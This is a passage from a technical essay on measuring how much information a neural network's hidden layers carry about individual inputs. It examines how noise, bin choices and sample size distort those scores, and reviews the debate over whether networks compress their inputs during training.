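| Two tanh units, random weights | 1 and 1 | ∞ and ∞ |

The top row is the most favourable case for the method, since the scores for normal inputs reflect how strongly the unit responds to each one. They no longer do once a second unit is added. If forty continuous measurements feed 64 tanh units with random weights, every measurement can be recovered. With ten units, none can be recovered, provided the measurements vary freely, and the scores are typically finite. Later layers cannot recover what a narrow layer has lost.

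ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can also lose information. A "dead" unit, which outputs 0 for every case in the data, carries no information. But a unit that outputs 0 only some of the time can still have an infinite score. For example, if a ReLU unit copies a mean-zero normal input whenever it is positive, its output equals the input half the time, which is enough to make the mutual information infinite.

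Amjad and Geiger give an example with one input and two ReLU units. The output is 0 up to a threshold, then rises along a slope, then stays flat. If the data lie in separate intervals and the slope falls in a gap between them, the output has only two values, so it carries at most 1 bit about the input. Moving the slope within the gap doesn't change this information, but it becomes infinite if the slope overlaps the data. In networks of this kind, the exact mutual information is therefore constant over large ranges of weights and then jumps.

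Computers also store activations with limited precision, so no stored activation can carry infinite information. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once the weighted sum exceeds about 9, so sums of 10 and 20 give the same stored activation. In networks that allow only a few activation values per unit, researchers can calculate the information exactly.

### Language models

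*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard large language models almost surely preserve the differences between their inputs, even though attention, normalisation and nonlinear units each map many inputs to one output when taken separately. The result covers decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts give different activation vectors at the last token after any finite number of training steps.

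The proof starts from the squared distance between the two prompts' vectors, as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore avoid the set where the vectors coincide. A training step cannot map a region of weights with volume into a set without any, so the trained weights avoid that set too.

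The proof requires smooth activation functions, and one can deliberately break the result, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Storing activations at low precision can make different prompts collide on the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

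The last token's vector alone therefore has I(X_i;H) = S(X_i) for the token at every position i. A ranking by mutual information puts the positions where the wording varies most first and gives a fixed opening phrase a score of zero, even if the model's answer depends heavily on that phrase. The theorem also casts doubt on comparisons between layers. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* reported that, in next-token models, information about the current token fell with depth. Where the theorem's conditions hold, the true value is the token's entropy at every depth, so the fall must come from the estimator.

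### What one can recover in practice

An injective layer guarantees only that a perfect decoder exists. Nikolaou and colleagues built one for language models. It requires the activation vectors for every position in a layer. Working from left to right, it tries tokens from the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise explains that injectivity in the language model GPT-2 ensures there is only one correct answer, but computing it is the difficult part.

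Spiridonov and colleagues measured something closer to what a simple decoder can do. They studied convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same filters to one small patch at a time. For each layer they collected the patches it received, recorded the resulting activations, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches. Their score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction)/(variance of the patches)

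on images that they had not used to fit the decoder. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the average.

They tested nine image classifiers. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, R² fell from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the networks, but only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2. The number of directions of variation in the patches, relative to the number of filters, predicted R² more consistently than depth did. Where the filters outnumbered the directions needed to explain 98% of the variance, R² was close to 1 at any depth. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer with 0.85 received patches with only about half as many directions of variation as the others.

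Training affected recoverability less than one might expect. In ten of 13 trained networks (the nine above and four trained on smaller images), the trained layers were on average less recoverable than layers of the same shape with random weights, but the average gap was never larger than about 0.1. High recoverability is thus weak evidence that a layer has learned to preserve something useful.

Each score covers a whole patch of a layer's input, which beyond the first layer consists of activations rather than pixels, so these results don't rank the network's individual inputs. One could score each input X_i by fitting a separate decoder from H to it. These scores would be finite and would depend on the weights, but also on the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders kept raising R² in layers with a real bottleneck, so they treat their values as lower bounds.

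R² and mutual information can also rank filters differently. The researchers modelled the patches entering four layers of ResNet18 as normally distributed and added noise to the outputs, which let them calculate the information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level (206 bits against 261 in one case). But in two of those three, at low noise, the patches were easier to reconstruct from the trained filters' outputs. This can happen because R² depends mainly on the directions in which the patches vary most, while mutual information depends on every direction that the noise doesn't obscure.

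### Adding noise

The most common way to make the value finite is to add random noise Z to the activations and measure I(X_i;H+Z). Noise with a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, blurs the fine variations that made the value infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already suggested adding a small amount of noise in 2017 to make the measurement sensitive to the complexity of the function.

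The mutual information depends on how much noise is added. If a unit copies a standard normal input and the noise Z has standard deviation σ, the information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²). This gives 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01, and it grows without bound as σ shrinks. The noise level is therefore part of the definition of the score, and a statement such as "the layer carries 3.3 bits about temperature" means little without it.

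The choice of σ can also change the ranking. Suppose unit H_1 copies a coin flip as 0 or 1, and unit H_2 represents another input with 16 equally likely values, spaced 0.01 apart. With σ = 0.001, all 16 values remain distinguishable, so the second input scores about 4 bits and the coin flip scores 1. With σ = 0.1, the coin flip still scores nearly 1 bit, but the second input drops below 0.14 bits.

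Noise also removes the invariance that made mutual information attractive. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any prediction. It does double the layer's activations, which has the same effect on the score as halving the noise, so two networks that make identical predictions can have different scores.

Geiger compares the noise's standard deviation, σ, to the width of a bin. Activations much closer together than σ count as one, and those much further apart count as separate. If the data form a few tight clusters, the information about the whole input is roughly the entropy of the cluster labels. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) likewise describes the noisy value as a geometric picture of the layer. Such a picture can be useful, but how far apart a layer places its inputs is different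 from what information it contains.

One can add the noise only for the measurement or build it into the network. In the first case, the score counts distinctions finer than σ as lost, although later layers can still use them. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore trained networks with independent normal noise in every hidden unit, so that later layers receive the blurred values. Their small example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only 3 belongs to the positive class. At first the noise may leave all four outputs distinguishable, so the mutual information is 2 bits if the inputs are equally likely. If training pushes the outputs for the three negative cases so close together that the noise hides their differences, only 0.81 bits remain, whereas without noise the value would stay at 2 bits.

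Their noisy networks approximated ordinary ones well as long as σ was small. On handwritten digits, the average number of validation errors was 50 without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. But less noise makes the information harder to estimate, and Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes had to use more noise than was best for the network's accuracy to get reliable estimates. The number of samples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of units. For one experiment, their theoretical guarantee that the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 10% required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result.

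These experiments measured I(X;H) for the whole input. Scoring a single input X_i is harder, because it also requires knowing how the activations vary when X_i is fixed and the other inputs change.

Noise can also be added to the inputs. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2023) found that putting noise in the inputs rather than the representation gave better performance and representations more like those of a deterministic network. Input noise also solves the scaling problem, because doubling the activations doubles the effect of the noise. But it brings back the original difficulty with rankings, because the score doesn't depend on the weights if the layer is injective. Such a layer preserves the noisy input exactly, so the score is the finite amount of information that the noisy input vector carries about X_i. For independent normal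 inputs with equal noise, the input with the largest variance always ranks first.

### Renormalised mutual information

Sarra, Aiello and Marquardt (2021), in *Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery*, start from input noise and then remove it. They wanted to compare "features", meaning quantities calculated from a complicated physical system to summarise it. A hidden unit is a feature in this sense.

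If the noise on the inputs is small, the information between X and H splits into two parts. One part depends on the feature and stays finite as the noise shrinks. The other grows without limit, but it depends only on the noise level and the number of features, so it is the same for any two features that one might want to compare. Dropping it leaves

Ĩ(X;H) = s(H) − E[log √det(J Jᵀ)]

Here s(H) is the differential entropy, which is the continuous counterpart of S and can be negative. J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs. For one feature, the square root is the length of its gradient.

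Suppose two inputs are independent and normal, X_1 with variance 4 and X_2 with variance 1, and the features are X_1 and 100X_2. Multiplying X_2 by 100 raises its differential entropy by log₂ 100 bits, but it also makes the gradient 100 times as long, and the two effects cancel. X_1 therefore scores exactly 1 bit higher, with or without the factor of 100. If noise of standard deviation 1 were added to the features themselves, the mutual information would be 1.2 bits for X_1 and 6.6 bits for 100X_2, which would rank higher only because of the scaling.

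Sarra and colleagues trained small networks to produce features with the highest possible Ĩ. In a simulated field containing a wave packet at a random position, a second network predicted the position more accurately from the trained feature than from any alternative, including the first principal component. For simulated liquid drops, the trained features did almost as well as the researchers' best hand-designed ones.

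With this repair, a constant feature scores minus infinity instead of zero, so zero no longer means independence, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The measure is also no longer symmetric. It needs a common scale for the inputs, because it assumes equally large noise on all of them. With weather data, someone would have to decide how many units of air pressure are equivalent to one degree, and that choice can change the result. The tests used only one or two features at a time, and the formula fails if there are more features than inputs, because the determinant is then zero.

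More importantly, Ĩ compares features by how much information they carry about the whole input, so it could rank hidden units, but it doesn't rank inputs. Sarra and colleagues show that if a layer is injective and has as many units as there are inputs, Ĩ reduces to the differential entropy of the input, which again doesn't depend on the weights.

### A noisy channel for each input

The distributed information bottleneck makes the noise part of what the network learns. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, use it to measure how much information about each input a model needs for its predictions. It works as follows:

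1. A small encoder network turns each input X_i into the mean and spread of a normal distribution. A random draw from this distribution, U_i, replaces the input.
2. Another network predicts Y from all the U_i together. It can be as complex as one likes.
3. Training minimises β Σ I(U_i;X_i) − I(U;Y), where U is the vector of all the U_i.

The first term applies a penalty of β for every bit that passes through any of the channels, and the second rewards information about the target. Since nobody can calculate these terms directly, training uses an upper bound for the first, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each encoder's distribution and a fixed standard normal one. The bound also prevents the encoder from overcoming the noise with a much larger signal, because a large signal would move its distribution far from the standard normal and increase the penalty.

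β starts near zero, so that the model can learn the task with almost all the information available. It then rises during the same training run until no information gets through. The result is a whole series of models, with a record of how many bits each one takes from each input. This avoids having to choose one noise level for all the inputs, though the ranking can differ from one value of β to another.

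If Y is the XOR of two fair coins, sending both bits adds a penalty of 2β and provides 1 bit about Y, so it improves the objective whenever β is below 0.5. The method can therefore find inputs that are informative only together, even though I(X_i;Y) is zero for each. If X_2 is a copy of X_1 and Y equals both, sending one of them is enough, so the method picks one arbitrarily and allocates no information to the other.

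Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, tested the method on a circuit in which ten binary inputs pass through AND, OR and XOR gates to produce one binary output. All 1,024 input combinations were equally likely. They counted an input as selected if its channel transmitted at least 0.1 bits about it. At this scale they could estimate each I(U_i;X_i) to within about 0.01 bits, because each channel handles only one input and transmits little information.

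As the total information allowed into the model increased, the method first selected X_3, which passes through the fewest gates, and then the pair X_3 and X_10. Pairs of inputs with identical roles in the circuit received nearly identical amounts of information. A calculation of how much information every possible subset of inputs carries about Y showed that the method had found a majority of the most informative subsets in a single training run.

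Their earlier paper, *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022), states the result of a similar test more strongly, saying that every subset the method selected was the most informative of its size. The two statements are compatible because the method doesn't select a subset of every size. In the earlier test, it went from ten inputs to eight, dropping X_4 and X_5 together.

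X_10 feeds an XOR gate, but it is informative even without the gate's other input, because that input is on more often than not. If the other input were on 75% of the time, for example, X_10 alone would share 0.19 bits with the gate's output.

This is a good test because the right answer is known and the method did not have access to it, but the problem is small and its inputs are independent. For larger problems, nobody can check every subset. Murphy and Bassett also applied the method to 100 measurements of particle density in a simulated glass, to predict where the particles were about to rearrange. The model was right 71.8% of the time with one bit of information in total, and 91.3% with twenty bits, which was about as accurate as a standard classifier with full access to the measurements. This suggests that the bits were well chosen, though other choices might do as well.

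I(U_i;X_i) differs from I(X_i;H), even when the vector U is treated as the hidden layer. In the kiosk example, the model could close the temperature channel completely and rely on sunglasses. I(U_i;X_i) for temperature would then be zero, although the layer would still carry 0.531 bits about temperature through the sunglasses channel. This makes I(U_i;X_i) useful for measuring feature importance, because the model cannot be using an input whose channel carries no information.

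### Does it explain an existing network?

The distributed information bottleneck trains a new model, so it doesn't explain why a hospital's existing network flagged a patient. It shows only how a different network would handle the same data. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge this. They describe their method as interpretable by design, in contrast to methods that explain a finished model, and say they study a spectrum of models rather than a single trained one.

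I think the objection succeeds against any claim about a particular network. As the example with the copied input shows, two networks can be equally accurate but rely on different inputs, so we can't infer which copy the old network uses from which copy the new model uses. The objection is much weaker if the question is which measurements contain the information needed to predict Y. The existing network was then only a tool for answering that question, and a new model built for the purpose may well be better.

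Some methods instead insert a bottleneck into a network that is already trained. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) contrasts this with building the bottleneck in during training, which lets researchers study a model under the conditions it was optimised for. A network trained without noise may behave oddly when someone adds it. Methods that use an already trained network also still require choosing a penalty, and *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) points out that different values of β can lead to entirely different explanations.

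A compromise would be to train the distributed bottleneck to predict the existing network's output instead of Y, so that the result would describe that network's behaviour. It would show which inputs are enough to predict the output, but if inputs are correlated, the network may use different ones.

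## How the choice of bins changes the ranking

The simplest way to get a finite score is to divide the range of each unit's activation into intervals, called bins, and replace each activation with the number of its bin. We then count how often each input value occurs with each combination of bin numbers. The score is I(X_i;B(H)), where B(H) is the binned layer. It is finite even where I(X_i;H) is infinite, but it depends on the bins, just as the noisy score depended on the noise level.

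### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins require someone to choose the range they cover. The choice is easy for a tanh unit, which only produces values between −1 and 1. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so the range usually comes from the data, and it could end at the largest activation of that unit, of its layer or of the whole network. One extreme value can then spoil the estimate. If a unit's activations lie between 0 and 2, except for a single case at 100, twenty equal-width bins covering 0 to 100 are each 5 wide, and all the other cases fall in the first one.

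Equal-count bins have boundaries placed so that each bin holds the same number of cases, which makes the bins narrow where cases are dense and wide where they are sparse. They ignore distance, so activations a millionth apart may land in different bins while others 50 apart share one. Repeated values can also make equal counts impossible. If a ReLU unit outputs 0 for half the cases, they must all go in the same bin, so four bins can't hold a quarter each. According to *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014), equal-count bins can also flatten the peak in the joint distribution of two strongly related variables, which makes the mutual information estimate too low.

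*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* used eight bins per unit, with equal-width bins for small agents trained by reinforcement learning and equal-count bins for the language model Qwen3-0.6B. The language model's activations were so skewed that equal-width bins would "waste resolution". This choice is sensible, but the sizes of the two sets of estimates aren't comparable as a result. The study measured information between hidden units rather than between inputs and hidden units, but any score based on binned activations requires the same choice between kinds of bins.

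Continuous inputs need bins too, and the choice of bins can determine the ranking regardless of the network. Suppose a river's level falls in the lowest of ten equal-width bins on 95% of days, because the range includes rare floods. The binned level has at most 0.44 bits of entropy, so its mutual information with any hidden layer can't exceed that. A temperature spread evenly over ten bins can score up to 3.32 bits. Ten equal-count bins would give both inputs the same maximum.

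### The ceiling

A layer with d units and m bins per unit has m^d possible states, so its entropy cannot exceed d × log m, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck*. No input's score can exceed that limit either. One unit with four bins, as in Timme's study, can carry at most 2 bits. If one unit copied the month exactly (3.58 bits) and another copied the wind direction exactly (3 bits), both would score about 2 bits after binning.

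If the inputs are independent, the chain rule implies that their scores can't add up to more than the ceiling either, so a high score for one input leaves fewer bits for the others.

In a wide layer the ceiling is too high to matter. For example, 64 units with two bins each have a ceiling of 64 bits. But almost every case may then have its own combination of bins, which identifies the case, and every input scores its full entropy in the sample. Geiger describes a convolutional network, studied by Goldfeld and colleagues, in which every layer had nearly reached this point with only two bins per unit. (The distortion that comes from having too few cases is the subject of the next section.)

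The ceiling can also distort comparisons between layers. Geiger mentions a network whose third hidden layer had two units and whose fourth had twelve. Throughout training, the estimated information about the input was higher in the fourth layer than in the third, which violates the data processing inequality. This happened because the fourth layer had many more possible combinations of bins.

### A ranking that reverses

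In a small invented example, X_1 is 0 or 1 and X_2 is a whole number from 0 to 7. The two inputs are independent, and all values of each are equally likely. The layer has one unit, H = X_1 + 0.1·X_2. Its 16 possible activations, 0, 0.1, …, 0.7 and 1.0, 1.1, …, 1.7, are all different, so the layer is injective and the true scores are the entropies of the inputs, 1 bit for X_1 and 3 bits for X_2.

With bins of width 1 starting at 0, the first eight activations fall in one bin and the other eight in the next, so the bin number is X_1. X_1 therefore scores 1 bit and X_2 scores 0 bits. If the bins are narrow enough to separate all 16 activations, X_1 still scores 1 bit but X_2 scores 3 bits, which reverses the ranking.

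Multiplying the activation by ten gives H = 10·X_1 + X_2. The true mutual information doesn't change, but the activations are now whole numbers, so bins of width 1 separate all of them and X_2 moves into first place. The table gives the scores of X_1 and X_2 for several bin widths, with bins always starting at 0.

| Bin width | Scores for H (bits) | Scores for 10·H (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
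| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 1.56 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.125 | 1 and 2.5 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.0625 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The estimates also depend on where the bins start. Bins of width 1 that start at −0.5 instead of 0 give 0.52 bits for X_1 and 0.48 bits for X_2, nearly a tie.

Equal-count bins solve the scaling problem because their boundaries move with the activations, but the ranking still depends on the number of bins. Two bins give X_1 and X_2 scores of 1 and 0 bits, four give 1 and 1, eight give 1 and 2, and sixteen give 1 and 3. The scores would be the same if the unit were X_1 + 0.0001·X_2, even though X_2 would then barely affect the activation.

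Both rankings are valid. Wide bins rank X_1 higher because it moves the activation further (by 1, compared with at most 0.7 for X_2), while narrow bins rank X_2 higher because it has more possible values. If a ranking is reported without the bin width, readers can't tell which of these properties it reflects.

### The dispute over compression

The best evidence that this happens in real networks comes from the debate over whether networks compress their inputs during training. Those studies estimated I(X;H), not scores for individual inputs.

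Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported compression in networks of tanh units, using 30 equal-width bins between −1 and 1. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so every weighted sum above about 1.68 gives an activation in that bin. As a unit's weighted sums grow during training, more of its activations land in the two end bins, and the mutual information estimate will fall even if every activation is still different. According to Geiger, several studies found that tanh activations do move towards −1 and 1 in this way.

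As Lorenzen and colleagues recount, Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU units. They used 100 bins, set the upper limit to the largest activation at any point in training, and found that the compression phase disappeared. Tishby's side replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group then tried two estimators without bins and still found no compression phase. A third group tested the disputed ReLU example with an estimator called EDGE and found a compression phase.

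Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a problem with using one range for a whole ReLU network, because the largest activations differed by up to a factor of about 100 between layers and stages of training. A range wide enough for the most active layer can put every activation of a less active layer into the lowest bin. That layer would then score zero for every input, whatever information it contained.

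One adaptive method sets new bin boundaries for each layer at each stage of training, so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. Counting distinct values deals with the repeated zeros of ReLU units. In one ReLU network, adaptive bins showed compression that fixed bins did not. But the result depended on the random starting weights. Some ReLU networks compressed first and then gained information, some only gained it, and some did neither. Averaged over 50 starts, there was no clear compression. Tanh networks compressed the most, but networks using three kinds of unit that don't level off at both ends (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) also compressed.

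So estimates can show compression without saturation. It is less clear whether the adaptive estimates are better. Geiger finds them particularly difficult to interpret because the bins are narrower where activations accumulate. The bins also change from one measurement to the next, so the points on a falling curve aren't based on the same distinctions between activations.

More recent studies have not found a universal pattern either. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the standard analysis shows compression only for tanh. In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026) applied one equal-width histogram method to three image classifiers and interpreted only relative changes. Their ReLU networks tended to gain information about the input, while their tanh networks could gain or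 lose it, and networks could be accurate whether they gained or lost information. Keeping the method fixed makes such comparisons more consistent, but a change in the shape of the activations can still look like a change in information.

### Exact values in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues first varied only the number of bins, using the same task with 12 binary inputs and averaging over 50 runs. With 30 bins, the tanh network showed both phases in every layer, as in the original study. With 100 and 256 bins, the estimates rose, and both phases remained visible in the layers whose curves could still be told apart. The ReLU network showed no compression with 100 bins, as Saxe and colleagues had found. With 30 bins, some later ReLU layers appeared to have more information about the target than earlier ones, although the true values cannot increase from one layer to the next.

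The researchers then removed the need for bins by training quantised networks. During training, each network rounded every activation to one of 256 equally spaced values between the layer's minimum and maximum, and passed only the rounded values to later layers. Because all 4,096 input patterns were available, the researchers could count the layer's states and calculate I(X;H) exactly for that dataset.

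| Layer | Exact result with tanh | Exact result with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression, after some interruption | No compression, slight late increase |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Little or no compression |

These results support part of each side's case. In these networks, the output layer and the last hidden tanh layer did compress, and the hidden ReLU layers had no compression phase. But the earlier tanh layers, which had seemed to compress with 30 bins, barely changed. Lorenzen and colleagues say that the original results "were not artifacts of binning", which I think is too generous for those earlier layers.

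The exact results also don't show that binned estimates are right for ordinary networks. Rounding in a quantised network removes differences between activations, whereas bins applied afterwards ignore differences that the next layer still receives. When the researchers limited each activation to 16 values, the curves looked more like those from ordinary binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. Coarse bins may therefore ignore distinctions that a network needs.

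Computing mutual information exactly doesn't guarantee an informative result, either. On handwritten digits, the exact values for a ReLU network that narrowed to two hidden units changed during training, with small compression phases, but the network reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers were more than 95% accurate, but the mutual information for their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training.

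The same counting would give exact scores for single inputs. But if a layer in the 12-input task retained 11.9 of the 12 bits, every input would score between 0.9 and 1 bit, so the ranking would depend on tiny differences.

### Shrinking and clustering

Geiger explains much of this conflicting evidence geometrically. For example, if 512 cases from four equally common classes are plotted by their activations in a layer with two units, each class might form a tight cluster.

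- If the bins are much narrower than the gaps between neighbouring points, every case has its own bin and the estimate is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.
- If each cluster fits into a bin of its own, the estimate is 2 bits.
- If all four clusters fit into one bin, the estimate is 0 bits.

With fixed bins, the mutual information estimate can fall because the activations cluster or because they all shrink. Neither change necessarily destroys information, since the activations can remain distinct. Shrinking the activations by a factor of ten has the same effect on the estimate as making the bins ten times wider.

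Geiger concludes that results from different estimators can't really contradict each other, because they measure different things under the same axis labels. A decline in an estimate may still be worth knowing about, because if cases from the same class move closer together, the network is treating them more alike. This geometric reading is now fairly standard, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also describes binned estimates as a measure of geometric clustering.

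Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, so their activations were discrete without binning. In the examples they present in detail, information about the input was highest at the start of training. Binned estimates for ordinary networks usually start lower and then rise, probably because small random weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins, whereas a binary unit switches on or off however small its weighted sum is. The early rise in ordinary networks may therefore come from growing activations rather than from learning about the input.

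Most of the binary networks compressed later in training, many of them by at least 25%. This compression is not geometric, because the distance between two fixed values cannot shrink. It was not consistently associated with better accuracy.

### What carries over to single inputs

The same mechanism applies to a single-input score, because that score uses the same binned layer. However, none of these studies shows that a published ranking of inputs is wrong.

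Splitting existing bins can never lower an input's score on the same data, because the new bin number determines the old one. But it can raise some scores much more than others, as it did for X_2 in the example. Going from 30 bins to 100 doesn't simply split the old bins, so a score could go down.

Changes in I(X;B(H)) also don't determine how each input's score changes. If the estimate for the whole layer falls by 2 bits, one input's score may fall while another's rises. A compression curve therefore can't show that the layer is discarding the irrelevant inputs.

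Suppose a network makes no errors and its last hidden layer has one tight cluster for each class. With very wide bins, every input scores zero. With bins that separate only the clusters, each class has its own bin, so each input scores I(X_i;Y), as in Battiti's method. With very narrow bins, each input scores its own entropy if the layer is injective. All three sets of scores depend only on the data, so only widths between these three can show how this particular network arranges its inputs, and the ranking may be changing at those widths.

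For two XOR inputs, each a fair coin flip, each input's score would be 0, 0 and 1 bit at the three widths. Depending on the bin width, a researcher could therefore conclude that the layer contains no information about either input or complete information about both.

### Using the network's own states

One way to avoid choosing a bin width is to count discrete states that are already part of the network's computation. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) counts how often each set of experts occurs at each of 24 layers, and estimates the entropy of the selections and the mutual information between layers. The expert selections leave out everything else in the activations, however, and the paper uses its mutual information estimates mainly for qualitative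 comparison.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, judged that ordinary binning takes too much computation for large language models. They rescale every activation vector to length 1 and compare its direction with a set of random directions. They then divide the vector among these directions, giving the closest ones the most weight, rather than assigning it to a single bin. Because of the rescaling, doubling all the activations makes no difference, but the method also ignores any information in the vector's length. It replaces the bin width with two other choices, the number of directions and a "temperature" that controls how sharply the weights favour the closest ones.

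In a model with 7 billion parameters, Conklin and colleagues' estimate of the information about input tokens first rose and then slowly fell during training. A model with 1 billion parameters didn't reach the same compression. They consider the values useful for comparisons on the same data, but not the true entropy. Their estimate is closer to a single-input score than most of the evidence above because its simplest version measures information about the current token, but it averages over layers and doesn't rank the positions in a prompt.

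A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, the same units are on and the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses these regions instead of bins and estimates how much information they carry about the target Y. Across 75 small networks, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with those from eight equal-width bins per unit.

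One could score an input in the same way, by the information the region carries about it, but the result wouldn't be neutral, because the region captures which units are on but not how strongly. If we add a small positive constant to H in the two-input example, the unit is always above zero. A ReLU version is then always on, so there is only one region and both inputs score 0 bits, even though the activation determines both of them exactly.

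There can also be too many regions. On a breast cancer dataset with 114 test cases, the deepest layers of the two widest networks had about 0.90 and 0.96 regions per case. With nearly one region per case, the estimate approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything. To check this, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels for a different, seven-class task. A wide network was only 15.9% accurate on the true labels, but its regions still appeared to carry 2.43 of the 2.64 bits of information about them. Nearby points often belong to the same class, so a fine division of the input space carries information about the labels even when the network predicts them poorly.

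### What a bin sweep should report

A bin sweep repeats the calculation with different bins to see which results survive. Doubling the number of equal-width bins over a fixed range is convenient because each step splits the previous bins exactly. The report should include:

- **The bins themselves:** whether they are equal-width or equal-count, how many there are, where they start, and whether the range comes from a unit, a layer or the whole network. The same details are needed for any binned inputs.
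- **Every input's score at every setting,** so that readers can see where the order changes. A correlation between whole rankings could hide a reversal at the top.
- **The limits on the scores:** the entropy of each binned input and the ceiling d × log m.
- **How full the bins are:** the number of occupied states divided by the number of cases, and the share of occupied states that contain only one case. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports both figures for its regions.
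- **A scaling test:** the scores after multiplying the activations by a constant, with the bins left as they were. If the order changes, it depends on the scale of the activations.
- **A comparison network** with random weights or shuffled labels. If its ranking is much the same, the ranking probably owes little to what the original network learned.

It is also worth testing the estimator on data whose mutual information is known. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which converts hidden states into learned codes instead of bins, constructs two variables with 1,024 possible values each and mutual information that can be calculated exactly. It then represents each value with real hidden states from a language model and runs the estimator on them. A similar test for input rankings would add inputs with known scores and check whether the chosen bins rank them correctly.

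If two inputs change order during the sweep, the report should give both orders and the bin widths at which each holds. In the example, X_1 ranks first at widths of 1 and 0.5, and X_2 ranks first at 0.25 and below. Choosing a width because it ranks the expected input first would defeat the purpose of the sweep.

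## Bias from too few samples

Whatever bins we choose, we have to estimate the score from a limited number of cases. The plug-in estimate, which puts observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, tends to be above zero even when the variables are independent. This bias is larger for inputs with more possible values, so it can change the ranking of the inputs.

Most research on this problem comes from neuroscience, where experimenters use a limited number of trials to estimate how much information the activity of brain cells carries about a stimulus. The calculation is the same for a hidden layer, with the input X_i as the stimulus and the layer's binned state as the response.

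### Information from chance

Suppose a yes/no input has no connection with a hidden unit that is on half the time. In a sample of 50 "yes" cases and 50 "no" cases, the unit might be on in 28 of the "yes" cases and 23 of the "no" cases. The plug-in estimate is then 0.007 bits, although the true value is 0. If the counts were 23 and 28 instead, the estimate would still be 0.007 bits. Chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel, because the estimate is never negative.

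Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) give another explanation in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*. The score is S(H) − S(H|X_i), and small samples make the estimates of both entropies too low. The estimate of S(H|X_i) is usually further below its true value because it has to be made separately for each value of the input, from fewer cases. Subtracting it therefore makes the score too high.

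For independent variables, the average excess is approximately

(K_X − 1)(K_H − 1)/(2N) nats

where K_X is the number of values of the input, K_H the number of states of the layer, and N the number of samples. One nat is 1.44 bits. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derive a more general version, which also covers dependent variables:

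(Σ_x K_{H|x} − K_H − K_X + 1)/(2N) nats

Here K_{H|x} is the number of layer states that are possible when X_i = x. If every state can occur with every input value, this formula reduces to the shorter one. The bias can also be slightly negative. For example, if each layer state occurs with only one input value, the true score is the entropy of the input, which small samples underestimate.

Both formulas are approximations that hold for large samples. Ince and colleagues explain that every possible combination of stimulus and response must occur many times. In their simulation with 256 possible responses, the bias became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response.

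### When an irrelevant input ranks higher

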